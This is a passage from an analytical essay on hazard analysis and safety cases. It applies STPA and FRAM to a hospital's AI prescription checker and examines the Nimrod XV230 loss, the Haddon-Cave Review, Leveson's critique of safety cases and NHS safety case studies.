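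The fourth step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain why someone might take each unsafe action. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to examine what the person believes, how they make decisions and what feedback they receive. The managers may believe that the tool has made checking faster, because their figures show that pharmacists finish sooner and report few incidents. But pharmacists who skim also finish sooner, and report few incidents because they notice few. The pharmacist may believe that an unflagged prescription is safe because for months nearly all of them have been. The handbook's list of causes includes a way of making decisions that was adequate at first but became inadequate over time, which would lead an analyst fairly directly to Defeater A.

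The pharmacy example was invented to illustrate skimming, so finding skimming there doesn't test STPA. But the analysis also identifies the managers' mistaken belief, which the original safety case left out, and shows the same feedback loop as at the clinic. It suggests a requirement that managers may raise the target only after a test with planted errors, not because the queue is moving quickly.

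Mylius describes how to turn such results into a safety case. The top claim rests on claims that the hospital prevents each loss. Those rest on claims about hazards, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, with protective measures as evidence for the lowest claims. The pharmacy's assumption that the hospital will add staff when demand rises would become a claim about what managers do, supported by evidence. If staffing later changed, an engineer could trace which claims the change affected.

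### FRAM and ordinary variation

STPA works best where somebody is clearly directing somebody else. Much everyday work is less orderly, and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, suits it better. The analyst describes work as a set of functions, such as "write the prescription" and "check the prescription". For each one, the analyst notes its input and output, what must be true before it starts, the resources it uses, what guides it and how much time it has. The analyst then asks how each output normally varies and how that variation affects the functions that depend on that output.

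On Friday afternoons, for instance, doctors may write prescriptions late because many patients are going home. The porter still collects the drugs at four o'clock, so pharmacists shorten their checks, and the tool makes this feel safe. Each adjustment is sensible, but they coincide, which is the "resonance" in the method's name.

FRAM is useful for finding such combinations because it treats variation as normal and often helpful. But an analyst who describes the work from the procedure manual will model the work as imagined. The method also doesn't provide probabilities or a rule for when to stop looking.

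### Trials of STPA on AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems: one that warns of sepsis in premature babies, one that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and one that generates images from text for artists planning videos. They drew three control diagrams for each system, using information from developers and published work. For the image generator, they also held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

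The researchers found unsafe control actions of three broad types: malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and poor coordination between people. The last type included cases where developers had too little time before a launch to deal with safety requirements. A common cause was missing feedback between teams, such as when one group built a model from data another group had collected earlier. The diagrams also prompted the researchers to ask whether doctors were free to ignore the sepsis warning. If a hospital made using the system compulsory, the system would be directing the doctor.

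This shows that STPA can find organisational causes in AI projects. It provides little evidence that STPA can predict how users adapt, because both medical systems were still in development and nobody had yet spent months working with them. Rismani and colleagues argue that analysts can update the diagrams as people and models change, but they didn't follow any system long enough to test this.

Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI system working inside an AI company. The analysis added human and organisational causes that the sketch had not spelled out, including commercial pressure on the people responsible for safety. This was not a demanding comparison, because the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes, and recommends trying STPA on a real system, using details from its developers.

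*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a requirement that safeguards and oversight must match the deployed model's capabilities and autonomy "at all times". This requirement is also good for the pharmacy, but the hospital could breach it without any change to the model if pharmacists become less vigilant.

Leveson and Thomas make much stronger claims for STPA. They say that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. In some comparisons, the analysts studied a system that had already had an accident, without being told about the accident, and only STPA found the cause. This is a good test because the analysts couldn't work backwards from the answer. But Leveson and Thomas developed the method, and they don't give enough detail about the results to judge how fair the comparisons were. Finding more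 hazards than FMEA also doesn't show how many hazards STPA missed.

### Why the list is never complete

Leveson and Thomas say that their four categories of unsafe control action are "provably complete", meaning that any unsafe action an analyst thinks of will fit one of them. The analyst can still leave relevant people out of the diagram or fail to think of some circumstances. If the porter is missing from the pharmacy's diagram, the later steps won't reveal the effect of the four o'clock collection, however carefully the analyst does them.

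The fourth step is the most open-ended. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal version to help newcomers who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps. This should make gaps easier to spot, but reviewers will still miss those they don't know how to look for.

Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts' values and assumptions, and that the method needs time and expertise. They warn that a poor analysis could give outsiders false assurance. They add that describing relationships as control and feedback can miss joint decisions and social influence. In the pharmacy, for example, a new pharmacist may skim because the two senior colleagues do, although neither has authority over the newcomer.

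Even a good analysis describes an organisation at one moment. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 after TCAS and a ground controller gave conflicting instructions. The safety arrangements assumed that two controllers would be on duty and that airlines trained their pilots to follow TCAS in such a conflict. Leveson and Thomas report that the control centre had been leaving one controller alone at night for some time, and that the airline concerned had long since stopped training its pilots this way. Nobody seems to have been checking whether the assumptions still held. An analyst working from the official arrangements would have drawn the diagram incorrectly.

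### Observation and staged trials

The best way to correct an outdated or idealised diagram is to watch people work. An observer in the dispensary could notice the Friday rush, the porter and the habits of the senior pharmacists, none of which would appear in a specification. *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* similarly recommends involving users when a tool is developed and when it is introduced into clinical work, although mainly to make it fit that work better and to win users' trust.

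Observation before the tool arrives shows which pressures already exist. A hospital could then see how people respond to the tool by introducing it in stages, starting with one dispensary where a second pharmacist rechecks everything. Researchers could plant errors in the first week and again after one, three and six months, and compare busy shifts with quiet ones. They could also ask pharmacists which shortcuts they had found, as long as nobody would be punished for answering.

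How much observation reveals depends on how common the behaviour is. If a workaround occurs in one shift in five, someone who watches 20 shifts will almost certainly see it. If it occurs in one shift in 100, the chance is only about 18%, and a 95% chance would take roughly 300 shifts. People may also check more carefully when they know someone is watching. A trial also can't easily reproduce pressures that come later. For example, managers may leave the target alone while one dispensary tries the tool, then raise it once the whole hospital depends on it.

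Trials need their own safeguards. Uber's car was on a test drive when it killed the pedestrian, and the person meant to prevent such a crash had stopped watching. At the pharmacy, the second pharmacist should therefore recheck prescriptions without seeing the tool's flags, or both may come to rely on the tool.

A staged trial partly addresses the sceptic's objection, because some of the adaptation happens before full deployment. The safety case for the whole hospital can then use evidence of what pharmacists did after six months with the tool, though applying that evidence to other departments and busier periods still needs justification.

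### The competence shadow

Hazard analysts can come to over-rely on AI too. Mylius thinks language models could do more of the analysis and reduce the burden on experts, because STPA's steps are small and well defined. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, warns that an AI-generated list of hazards may narrow the range of hazards a human reviewer thinks of, and mathematically models how much this could matter.

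In the model, a person working alone finds 85% of the safety problems in a system and an AI working alone finds 65%. If the person reviewed the AI's list and still searched as well as before, together they would find about 95%. Siddique then reduces the reviewer's contribution in four ways:

- The AI's list frames the problem, so only 80% of the possible hazards remain easy to think of.
- Checking the list takes up most of the effort, which leaves 30% for looking beyond it.
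- Reviewers doubt hazards that the AI didn't mention, and keep only 70% of them.
- Managers see how fast the AI works and cut the time for the analysis to 60%.

Multiplying these figures shows that the reviewer keeps about 10% of their usual ability to find what the AI missed, so they find 8.6% of those hazards instead of 85%. Together, the AI and the reviewer find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086, or 68%, of all the hazards, well below what the reviewer would have found alone.

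Siddique chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Multiplying them may also count the same loss twice, since the reviewer might not have had time to look for a hazard they no longer think of anyway. The 68% therefore deserves little weight, but the general warning is more robust. If each of the four effects reduced the reviewer's ability by only a tenth, the total would still be about 85%, no better than the person working alone. With reductions of a twentieth, the total would be 89%, and the AI would be helping.

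A better AI would also change the result. With Siddique's original values, the formula implies that reviewing an AI's list beats working alone once the AI finds about 84% of the problems by itself (the paper gives 74%, which doesn't match its formula). Tests that Siddique cites found much weaker performance. In one, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced for an STPA. Those results are weak evidence of how the far stronger models of late 2026 would perform.

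Siddique compares four ways of dividing the work:

| Arrangement | Share of problems found |
|---|---|
| One person reviews the AI's analysis | 68% |
| The AI only formats and cross-references a person's analysis | 84% |
| Three people and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| A person analyses first, then asks the AI what is missing | 90% |

The comparison is biased towards working separately, because it sets three analysts against one reviewer. The formula for reviewing the AI's analysis gives 73% with three reviewers, and the formula for working separately gives 84% with one analyst. Working separately still does much better, although the size of the gap depends on the same invented values.

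Whether the analyst or the AI lists hazards first probably matters most for hazards that come from adaptation. Siddique thinks AI is strong on standards and documentation but lacks experience of how systems fail in operation and how the setting changes a risk. In one of his examples, an AI analysing a care robot lists mechanical failures and collisions but misses how a person with dementia might interact with it. At the pharmacy, an AI working only from the manuals could produce a long, sensible list that leaves out the porter. An analyst who has spent a week in the dispensary should therefore write down their own scenarios before asking the AI for more.

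A reader of the finished analysis can't tell whether the team did this. Siddique points out that a hazard table produced by careful independent thought can look identical to an AI draft that somebody merely edited. An assessor therefore has to check how the team produced the table as well as its contents.

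## What the Nimrod Review found and what it shows

Nobody made such a check on the safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. The safety case listed the fire hazard that destroyed one of the aircraft in 2006, but its writers never assessed that hazard properly, and the two organisations that should have checked their work approved it without reading it carefully. Papers on AI by Habli and colleagues and by Feakins and colleagues both cite the Nimrod as a warning. The Nimrod is better evidence of how organisations misuse safety cases than of what a safety case can express.

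### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was on a routine mission over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, the aviation barrister who later led an independent review of the accident, described the flight in a speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). Within 90 seconds of refuelling from a tanker aircraft, the crew received a fire warning and a smoke warning at almost the same time. They turned towards Kandahar. They couldn't reach the fire, and that part of the fuselage had no automatic extinguisher. Six minutes after the first warning, the pilot of a Harrier saw XV230 explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died.

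The Nimrod had a "cross-feed" duct that carried hot air between engines so that the crew could shut them down and restart them in flight, according to SPE, a society of petroleum engineers. The duct could reach about 400 degrees and ran through the bottom of a bay that also contained fuel pipes. The RAF's investigators had to cut short their search of the crash site because of enemy forces, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. From photographs and recordings, they concluded that fuel had probably collected in the bay and that the duct had ignited it.

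Haddon-Cave published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009 after a two-year inquiry. In its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he says he has no doubt that the duct started the fire. He thinks the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling, with a leaking coupling the next most likely source. The manufacturers had created the danger in stages, by fitting the duct in about 1969, connecting a cooling unit to it in about 1979, and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

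### How the safety case went wrong

The work on the Nimrod's safety case lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review as quoted by Pennington in *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, whose predecessors had built the aircraft, did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

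Haddon-Cave reports that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including the fire hazard from the duct, numbered H73. At meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left open. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the company's reports. The project team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

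In November 2004, four months before the work ended, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The Review calls this a missed "wake up call". Haddon-Cave thinks those involved undermined the whole exercise by assuming the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The doctors at the clinic came to trust their tool in much the same way, because its drafts had usually been right.

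The Review says that the safety case "missed the key dangers", which is true in the sense that nobody properly analysed H73. But somebody had identified and numbered it, so of the four senses of "capture", the clearest failure was in *acting* on the risk. Google DeepMind also kept the conclusion of its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro while leaving some recorded objections unresolved. However, it published those objections, so outside reviewers could find and criticise them. The Nimrod project team could also have found the open hazards in the reports it had commissioned.

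### The twelve shortcomings

Haddon-Cave looked beyond the Nimrod and concluded that "a significant proportion" of the Ministry's safety cases had similar problems, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Readers can't tell from that phrase how many cases he meant. He repeated the full list of twelve shortcomings in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

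Six of the twelve problems concern how the documents were produced. Safety cases were too long, used obscure language, and gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. They cost too much for the risks they dealt with. Project teams routinely hired outside consultants to write them, some of whom might never have seen the aircraft. The writers often aimed only to comply with the rules, which tended to produce the answer the customer wanted.

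The other six matter more for risks that come from use.

Safety cases had **too little operator input**, or none, although the people who fly and maintain an aircraft know most about it. The Review's summary says that the project team failed to ensure "adequate operator involvement" in BAE Systems' work. In the 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave goes further and says that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, was involved, and that very few people there knew the safety case existed. The head of RAF Air Command had asked for air and ground crews to take part in any review of the safety case, so that "current practices are fully understood". At the pharmacy, someone who wrote the safety case without speaking to the pharmacists could easily describe a careful two-minute check that no longer happened.

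Haddon-Cave lists reliance on old designs and neglect of ageing separately, but they lead to the same mistake. People writing safety cases for older aircraft relied on design documents from decades earlier and described the aircraft as designed, without considering wear or maintenance problems. This is the hardware version of confusing work as imagined with work as done. Changes in use can cause the same problem. The AAPWG, a working group on ageing military aircraft, warns that modifications or "other changes of use" may have invalidated earlier analyses of zonal hazards, which arise from what sits close together in one part of an aircraft. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it relied on a trial of the prescription checker that was run before staff had got used to the tool.

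**Assumed safety.** Authors argued that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be. Haddon-Cave thinks Goal Structuring Notation diagrams can encourage this, because the author starts with the conclusion at the top and looks for support. He has also seen diagrams that were yards long, and warns that people find false comfort in complexity. Hospital managers also assume safety when they take a lack of incident reports as proof of careful checking.

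Auditors checked whether people had followed the procedure for producing a safety case, not whether its contents were right. Pennington chaired the inquiry into a 2005 *E. coli* outbreak in South Wales that affected 157 people, mostly schoolchildren, and killed one. He found a similar failure in food safety. The butcher responsible had a written hazard plan, but it gave a physically impossible cooling speed for meat and left out the handling of bought-in products, where the errors that caused the outbreak occurred. The inspectors missed both problems.

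Finished safety cases weren't updated, and they stayed on shelves or in databases that front-line staff couldn't easily open. When staff can't read a safety case, they lose a simple way to notice that practice is drifting from its assumptions. The pharmacy's argument depends on each pharmacist reviewing at most 30 prescriptions an hour, but a manager who has never seen the argument has no reason to think that a target of 40 would undermine it.

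### Lord Cullen's earlier findings on the railways

Many of these criticisms had been made before. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, also investigated the 1999 collision of two trains at Ladbroke Grove in London. Haddon-Cave recounts that Cullen found railway safety cases tended to become bureaucratic, that companies relied too heavily on outside experts to write them, and that the writers cared more about complying with regulations than improving safety.

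One of Cullen's witnesses, an assistant chief inspector of railways, called the use of consultants for this work "completely ineffective", and said from experience that it would fail unless a company involved all parties. Some senior executives told the inquiry that their employees' contributions had been surprisingly valuable. A former railway inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate for the circumstances.

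That makes it hard to blame the failings of the Nimrod's safety case entirely on a few careless people at one company. The two inquiries are not fully independent evidence, though, because Haddon-Cave acknowledges a "huge debt" to Cullen's thinking. Both also began with an accident, so neither could show how often safety cases had led somebody to fix a problem before it killed anyone.

### A failure of diligence

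A safety case could easily have stated the fatal hazard on the Nimrod, and an ordinary hazard analysis could have found it. An engineer could have written the claim "fuel cannot reach any surface hot enough to ignite it", then tested it by tracing the pipes through the bay and working out where an overflow would go. The hot duct and the fuel pipes had been close together for decades.

Haddon-Cave reaches the same conclusion. He says that if the safety case had been prepared with proper skill, care and attention, the fire risks would have been identified and dealt with, and XV230 would have survived. It is very plausible that the risks would have been identified. Whether they would have been dealt with in time depends on how a project team under heavy pressure to save money would have responded. The team would have had about two years between the 2004 meetings and the accident, which was probably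 enough time to restrict the use of the duct or of refuelling, even if a permanent repair took longer.

The accident is therefore poor support for the view that safety cases can't capture risks that emerge from use. It shows that an organisation can list a hazard, pay an independent adviser, and still do nothing useful. This should worry hospitals, since pharmacists' skimming is harder to investigate than a hot duct. An engineer who inspected the Nimrod's bay late would still have found the duct next to the fuel pipes, but a hospital that measured its pharmacists' checking only once, in the first month, might find nothing wrong.

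### Drift around the aircraft

But the RAF's use of the Nimrod changed in ways that made the old design more dangerous. Its designers had not planned for refuelling in the air. The RAF Museum's *Air-to-air refuelling in the Falklands War* recounts that the Ministry ordered the equipment on 13 April 1982, soon after Argentina invaded the islands, and that the first test flight took place 17 days later. Engineers had to scavenge parts from museums and scrapyards. The equipment succeeded in letting one Nimrod stay on patrol for 19 hours. The RAF had bought the aircraft for patrols over the sea, but later used it heavily in operations over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan.

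The aircraft were also getting older. The Ministry had planned to retire this version in 2006, but its replacement was late. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had caused little alarm, which Haddon-Cave calls a normalisation of deviance. Managers were not monitoring whether leaks were becoming more common.

The hot duct doesn't qualify as an emergent risk by the rough test, because the danger came from the design and its later modifications. But how people used the aircraft affected the likelihood of a fire. Suppose, for illustration, that one refuelling in 10,000 ends in a fire. A fleet that refuels in the air ten times a year can expect one fire in 1,000 years, but if it refuels 500 times a year, it can expect one in 20 years. Someone who classified the hazard as tolerable at the lower rate would need to reassess it at the higher rate, even if the aircraft hadn't changed. A safety case could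 cover this by stating the number of refuellings it assumes and requiring a review when the fleet exceeds that number.

Drift also affected the people responsible for safety. Chapter 13 of the Review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes a 1998 report in which an RAF team warned of staff shortages, declining experience and a growing conflict between resources and demands. Officials dismissed its concerns as "crew-room level, emotive comment". The Ministry's logistics organisation then had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years while it reorganised repeatedly and supported two wars. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that the culture had changed and by 2004 an ambitious officer needed to master the budget rather than airworthiness.

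This fits Rasmussen's account of drift. Haddon-Cave says the pressures distracted the leaders of the Nimrod project team from the safety case, which partly explains their failures without excusing them. The evidence comes mainly from documents and interviews, so it can't show how much difference each pressure made. Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, thinks the Review doesn't adequately support its claim that business principles contributed to the accident.

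If the pressures did have this effect, they weakened the safety case as well as the aircraft's maintenance. Similarly, a budget cut at the hospital that leaves pharmacists less time to check prescriptions may also leave the safety manager less time to find out whether they are checking them. The hospital could reduce this risk by having someone paid from outside the pharmacy's budget test what share of errors the pharmacists catch.

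### Haddon-Cave's "Risk Case"

Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly, and he proposed that the Ministry keep them in a different form. Each type of aircraft would have one concise document, maintained throughout the aircraft's life and backed by a single register of risks. The armed forces or their regulator would write it instead of a contractor, and front-line operators and maintainers would have "a major role". It would follow six principles, abbreviated as SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

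He also wanted to call it a "Risk Case", to remind authors that their job was to manage risk, not to assume safety. He proposed defining it as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). This is much easier to remember than the definition in Defence Standard 00-56, but it omits the words "for a given application in a given environment", which tie a safety case to a particular use. An author following the shorter definition would have less to remind them to check whether that use had changed.

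Writing the document in-house would not have been enough to save XV230, either. BAE Systems left H73 unassessed, but the Ministry's own project team called it tolerable. The important part of "home-grown" is therefore involving the people who do the work, though even they may have blind spots. Ground crew who had dealt with small leaks for years could have explained exactly where the fuel went, but might also have regarded the leaks as normal. A good team would also include somebody who had never seen a Nimrod leak and would be alarmed enough to ask questions about it.

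### What the Ministry did with the proposal

In December 2009 the government accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations, as Haddon-Cave noted in a statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009). It rejected the new name for safety cases. The official response, reproduced in the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, said that renaming them would "add confusion" and that the Ministry could achieve the same purpose without it. The Ministry accepted the six principles and the role for front-line staff. It still relied on industry for the initial safety case on a design, and it gave ownership of the in-service case to the senior officers responsible for operating each aircraft, whereas Haddon-Cave had wanted the regulator to own it. There is a good argument for the Ministry's choice of owner, because a regulator that owns a safety case is badly placed to judge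 it.

The panel assessed progress in 2012, two years after the Ministry had set up a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. It found that operators and maintainers were "increasingly involved" in safety cases, but that this was still developing. It marked the recommendation for a single, concise case as completed because the requirements were now in the regulations, but said it had not examined in detail whether safety cases had become slimmer or more consistent. The panel had therefore confirmed that a rule existed but left the documents themselves largely unchecked, a weakness Haddon-Cave had criticised in audits.

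The Ministry accepted the shorter definition for military aviation, and in 2012 the regulator expected the next issue of Defence Standard 00-56 to include it, but the 2023 issue still uses the longer one. Online guidance from ASEMS, the Ministry's safety management system for equipment, also keeps the old name. It says that safety cases preserve knowledge when staff move on, and that courts give written evidence more weight than spoken testimony, among other reasons for having them. The second reason gives an organisation an incentive to have the document even if nobody uses it. Some of the Review's influence has lasted, though. A notice from HAW Hamburg (2025), a German university, advertises a lecture on the safety case for a new RAF Chinook helicopter and describes a drive for "proportionality and pragmatism" without losing rigour.

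The term "risk case" has since reappeared in AI. Feakins and colleagues criticise an influential paper by Clymer and colleagues for suggesting that reviewers consider risk cases alongside safety cases. They object that authorities such as the Ministry had reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. The second point is correct, but the first is too broad, because the Ministry rejected the name and accepted most of what Haddon-Cave wanted it to mean.

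The Ministry's decision is also weak evidence against having a second document. Haddon-Cave complained that authors set out to show that a system was safe and then found what they were looking for. A separate team assigned to argue that the system is dangerous would address that complaint more directly than a new title would. At the pharmacy, such a team might argue that the pharmacists had stopped checking unflagged prescriptions, and the hospital would have to answer with recent measurements of how many dangerous ones of these the pharmacists caught.

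## Whether safety cases become paperwork

Critics of safety cases don't think the Nimrod's was exceptional. They expect safety cases in general to reassure people without informing them, even when nobody involved is careless:

1. The author of a safety case sets out to show that a system is safe.
2. People who want a particular conclusion look harder for evidence that supports it, and judge that evidence less strictly.
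3. Reviewers mostly check whether the document has the right form.
4. Therefore, a finished safety case will reassure its readers whether or not the system is safe.

A safety case is informative only if an unsafe system would probably have failed to get one. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of the AI tools on sale to hospitals are safe in use. If authors can write a convincing safety case for 95% of the safe tools and 90% of the unsafe ones, a hospital that reads a convincing case should raise its confidence in the tool from 90% to only 90.5%. If a strict reviewer would pass 80% of the safe tools and 20% of the unsafe ones, the hospital could be 97% confident in a tool that passed.

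Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour welcome evidence, can affect assumptions too. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what past disasters can teach AI developers, describes how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank's bond portfolio. The bank responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors began the run that destroyed it. A hospital could do much the same if it tested its pharmacists, disliked the result, and dismissed it by assuming that the test day was unusually busy.

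### Leveson's critique and Wilkinson's reply

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that anyone can find a way to argue that something is safe, and produce evidence for it, whether it is safe or not. She concludes that certifiers shouldn't base their decisions on such arguments. She would rather have engineers look for hazards from the start and design them out.

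In her example of an analysis that changed something, assessors who were not advocates for a new missile defence system looked for ways it might launch a missile by accident. They found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. A hospital could apply the same test to its own safety cases by asking what it had delayed or redesigned because of them.

Leveson exaggerates when she says the Nimrod investigation blamed the accident primarily on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft, and he wanted the Ministry to keep using safety cases but improve them.

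Leveson also claims in her 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil and gas for ten years and helped to design Australia's offshore regulator, objects in his reply, *A review of “The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation”*, that she gave no source for this and that published North Sea figures don't support it. But the figures he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case rules began, so they can't show what the rules changed.

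Wilkinson has a better answer to the charge of bias. He agrees that people who write safety cases are prone to it, and says this is why Britain and Australia put so much emphasis on a regulator who rigorously challenges each offshore safety case. In the invented example, a strict reviewer cut the share of unsafe tools that passed from 90% to 20%. Whether a real regulator can do that depends on its staff, and Wilkinson thinks British and Australian offshore regulators have had higher status and pay than American ones, at least in the past.

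He also points out that prescriptive rules themselves imply that anyone who follows them will be safe. Leveson had compared safety cases with the way the US Navy runs its nuclear submarines. Wilkinson replies that one organisation runs that fleet and it has only a few classes of vessel, whereas many companies run offshore platforms and most platforms are unique. AI tools are more like the platforms in this respect. The same prescription checker may run in a quiet weekday dispensary and in an emergency department at night, and one set of rules is unlikely to suit both.

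### Too late for the designers, too early for the users

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, accept in *Safety Cases* (2021) that confirmation bias is a credible worry. They reject some other criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers produce a safety case only at the end of development.

The word "only" makes that premise easy to refute, but late safety cases are common enough to matter. In slides from a 2019 railway signalling conference (IRSE, 2019), a safety manager describes trying to fix the problem by requesting evidence during development instead of collecting it afterwards. Most of the evidence still arrived at the end, with much of the work in the last weeks or even days. The slides also quote Tim Kelly, a York researcher who did much to develop the method, warning in 2003 against leaving a safety case until late in a project.

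In 2008 Kelly published a list of ways safety cases go wrong. One is "shelf-ware", a safety case that nobody consults once it is written. Another is an imbalance of skills between a safety case's developers and its assessors. An assessor who knows much less than the author can check the layout of the argument but may miss a bad engineering assumption. For AI the imbalance can run in both directions, since a hospital's assessor may know little about the model and the model's developer may know little about dispensaries.

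In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) names confirmation bias, late assurance and paperwork as weaknesses of current practice, and says that ineffective safety cases far outnumber good ones.

Timing is also a problem when the risk comes from users. A safety case finished the week before launch comes too late to influence the tool's design, and it can't include evidence of how pharmacists behave after six months with the tool. Starting work a year sooner would help with the design but wouldn't supply that evidence.

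### Evidence that safety cases work

Leveson and Wilkinson both acknowledge that there has been little rigorous research on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Wilkinson relies mainly on a 2003 review of Britain's offshore rules by the consultants Vectra. Vectra found "good support" for the view that the rules had improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before writing a safety case. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned the cost. But Vectra reviewed perceived benefits, and a company that has spent heavily on a safety case may want to believe that it helped.

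In 2021, Habli and colleagues found little serious research on whether safety cases are worth the effort they take from other safety work. The main study, by Rinehart and colleagues for NASA, relied on published literature and practitioners' self-reports in interviews. Habli and colleagues describe reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. They add that most other safety methods have equally poor support, so weak evidence for safety cases is not a reason to prefer another method.

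Disasters are too rare to show directly whether safety cases prevent them. Suppose one oil platform in 1,000 has a major accident each year, and safety cases halve that rate. Researchers would need about 45,000 platform-years with safety cases, and the same number without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of other differences between the two groups.

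Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how safety cases are supposed to help, including whether writing one changes what engineers believe about their system and whether those engineers then change the design. They sketch a comparison of three ways to assure aircraft software: an explicit safety argument, a log of hazards, and the documents that the industry's software guidelines require. One plausible hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument adds very little for a wheel-braking system but reduces incidents for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. If so, safety cases should be well suited to AI tools in hospitals, because these tools are new.

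User adaptation would be easier to study than oil disasters because pharmacists missing dangerous prescriptions is far more common than oil platform explosions. A group of hospitals could randomly choose half their dispensaries to write a safety case for the prescription checker. Six months later, researchers could plant the same errors in all the dispensaries and compare how many the pharmacists caught. The trial would show whether writing a safety case changes behaviour at work, which no one has established for the offshore industry.

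### Thirteen safety cases in the NHS

The closest study so far took place in British hospitals, before the current generation of AI tools. In *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety*, Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023) followed a programme that ran from 2011 to 2016, in which clinical teams at nine National Health Service sites wrote safety cases for tasks such as prescribing on an emergency ward. The researchers held 143 interviews and analysed 13 safety cases. No regulator was involved, and the teams wrote mainly for their own hospitals' senior leaders.

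Writing the safety cases did reveal hazards. The 11 documents that gave a number listed a median of 22 hazards, ranging from 5 to 99. The teams talked to the staff who did the work and mapped how patients moved through the hospital. One participant described finding out, after years in the same hospital, about things colleagues did that had never come to light. This is some of the best evidence that a safety case can reveal the difference between work as imagined and work as done.

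Some teams openly admitted that their systems were unsafe. One found 99 ways care could fail and wrote that the system needed a radical redesign. Another told its hospital's board that its processes were unsafe, which a participant described as very brave. Others were more guarded about the risks that remained. None of the 13 safety cases made an unambiguous claim of safety with strong support, and none explicitly discussed whether risks were as low as reasonably practicable. They failed by the usual standard, because a safety case is supposed to end in a claim that the system is acceptably safe. But the most open ones were far more candid than the Nimrod safety case.

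The difference probably lies in what the authors stood to gain. BAE Systems had a contract to finish, whereas some of the hospital teams hoped an alarming document would get them attention and money from senior managers. Confirmation bias favours whatever conclusion the author wants, and an author who needs more staff may want to find danger. A hospital could therefore ask its pharmacists, who would benefit from a lower hourly target, to write the part of the safety case about checking. Someone else would have to review that part for exaggeration.

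The teams could address some hazards by improving communication or clarifying who was responsible for a task, but every site also found problems that its front-line staff couldn't solve, such as staffing levels. Teams often resorted to training and new procedures, which are weak remedies. Even the hospitals' boards couldn't solve some of the problems, because the solutions depended on money or cooperation from the wider health system. At one meeting the researchers observed, staff left some desirable changes out of their notes because they knew they could never make them. A hazard that pharmacists consider impossible to fix could be left out of a safety case in the same way, without anyone intending to hide it.

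Senior leaders hesitated partly because they had to weigh a safety case's hazards, which had not yet hurt anyone, against problems that already had. One compared this to councils that wait for a death before they pay for a pedestrian crossing. Others worried that the few areas with a safety case would draw money away from worse problems elsewhere, or that a hospital with hundreds of safety cases would have nobody to read them.

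Liberati and colleagues could not measure whether the programme made patients safer, partly because the data were poor. Some teams claimed improvements that statistical analysis didn't support. Because no regulator could demand changes, the study can't show whether outside pressure would have got more of the hazards fixed or made the people writing the safety cases less candid.

### The argument reaches AI

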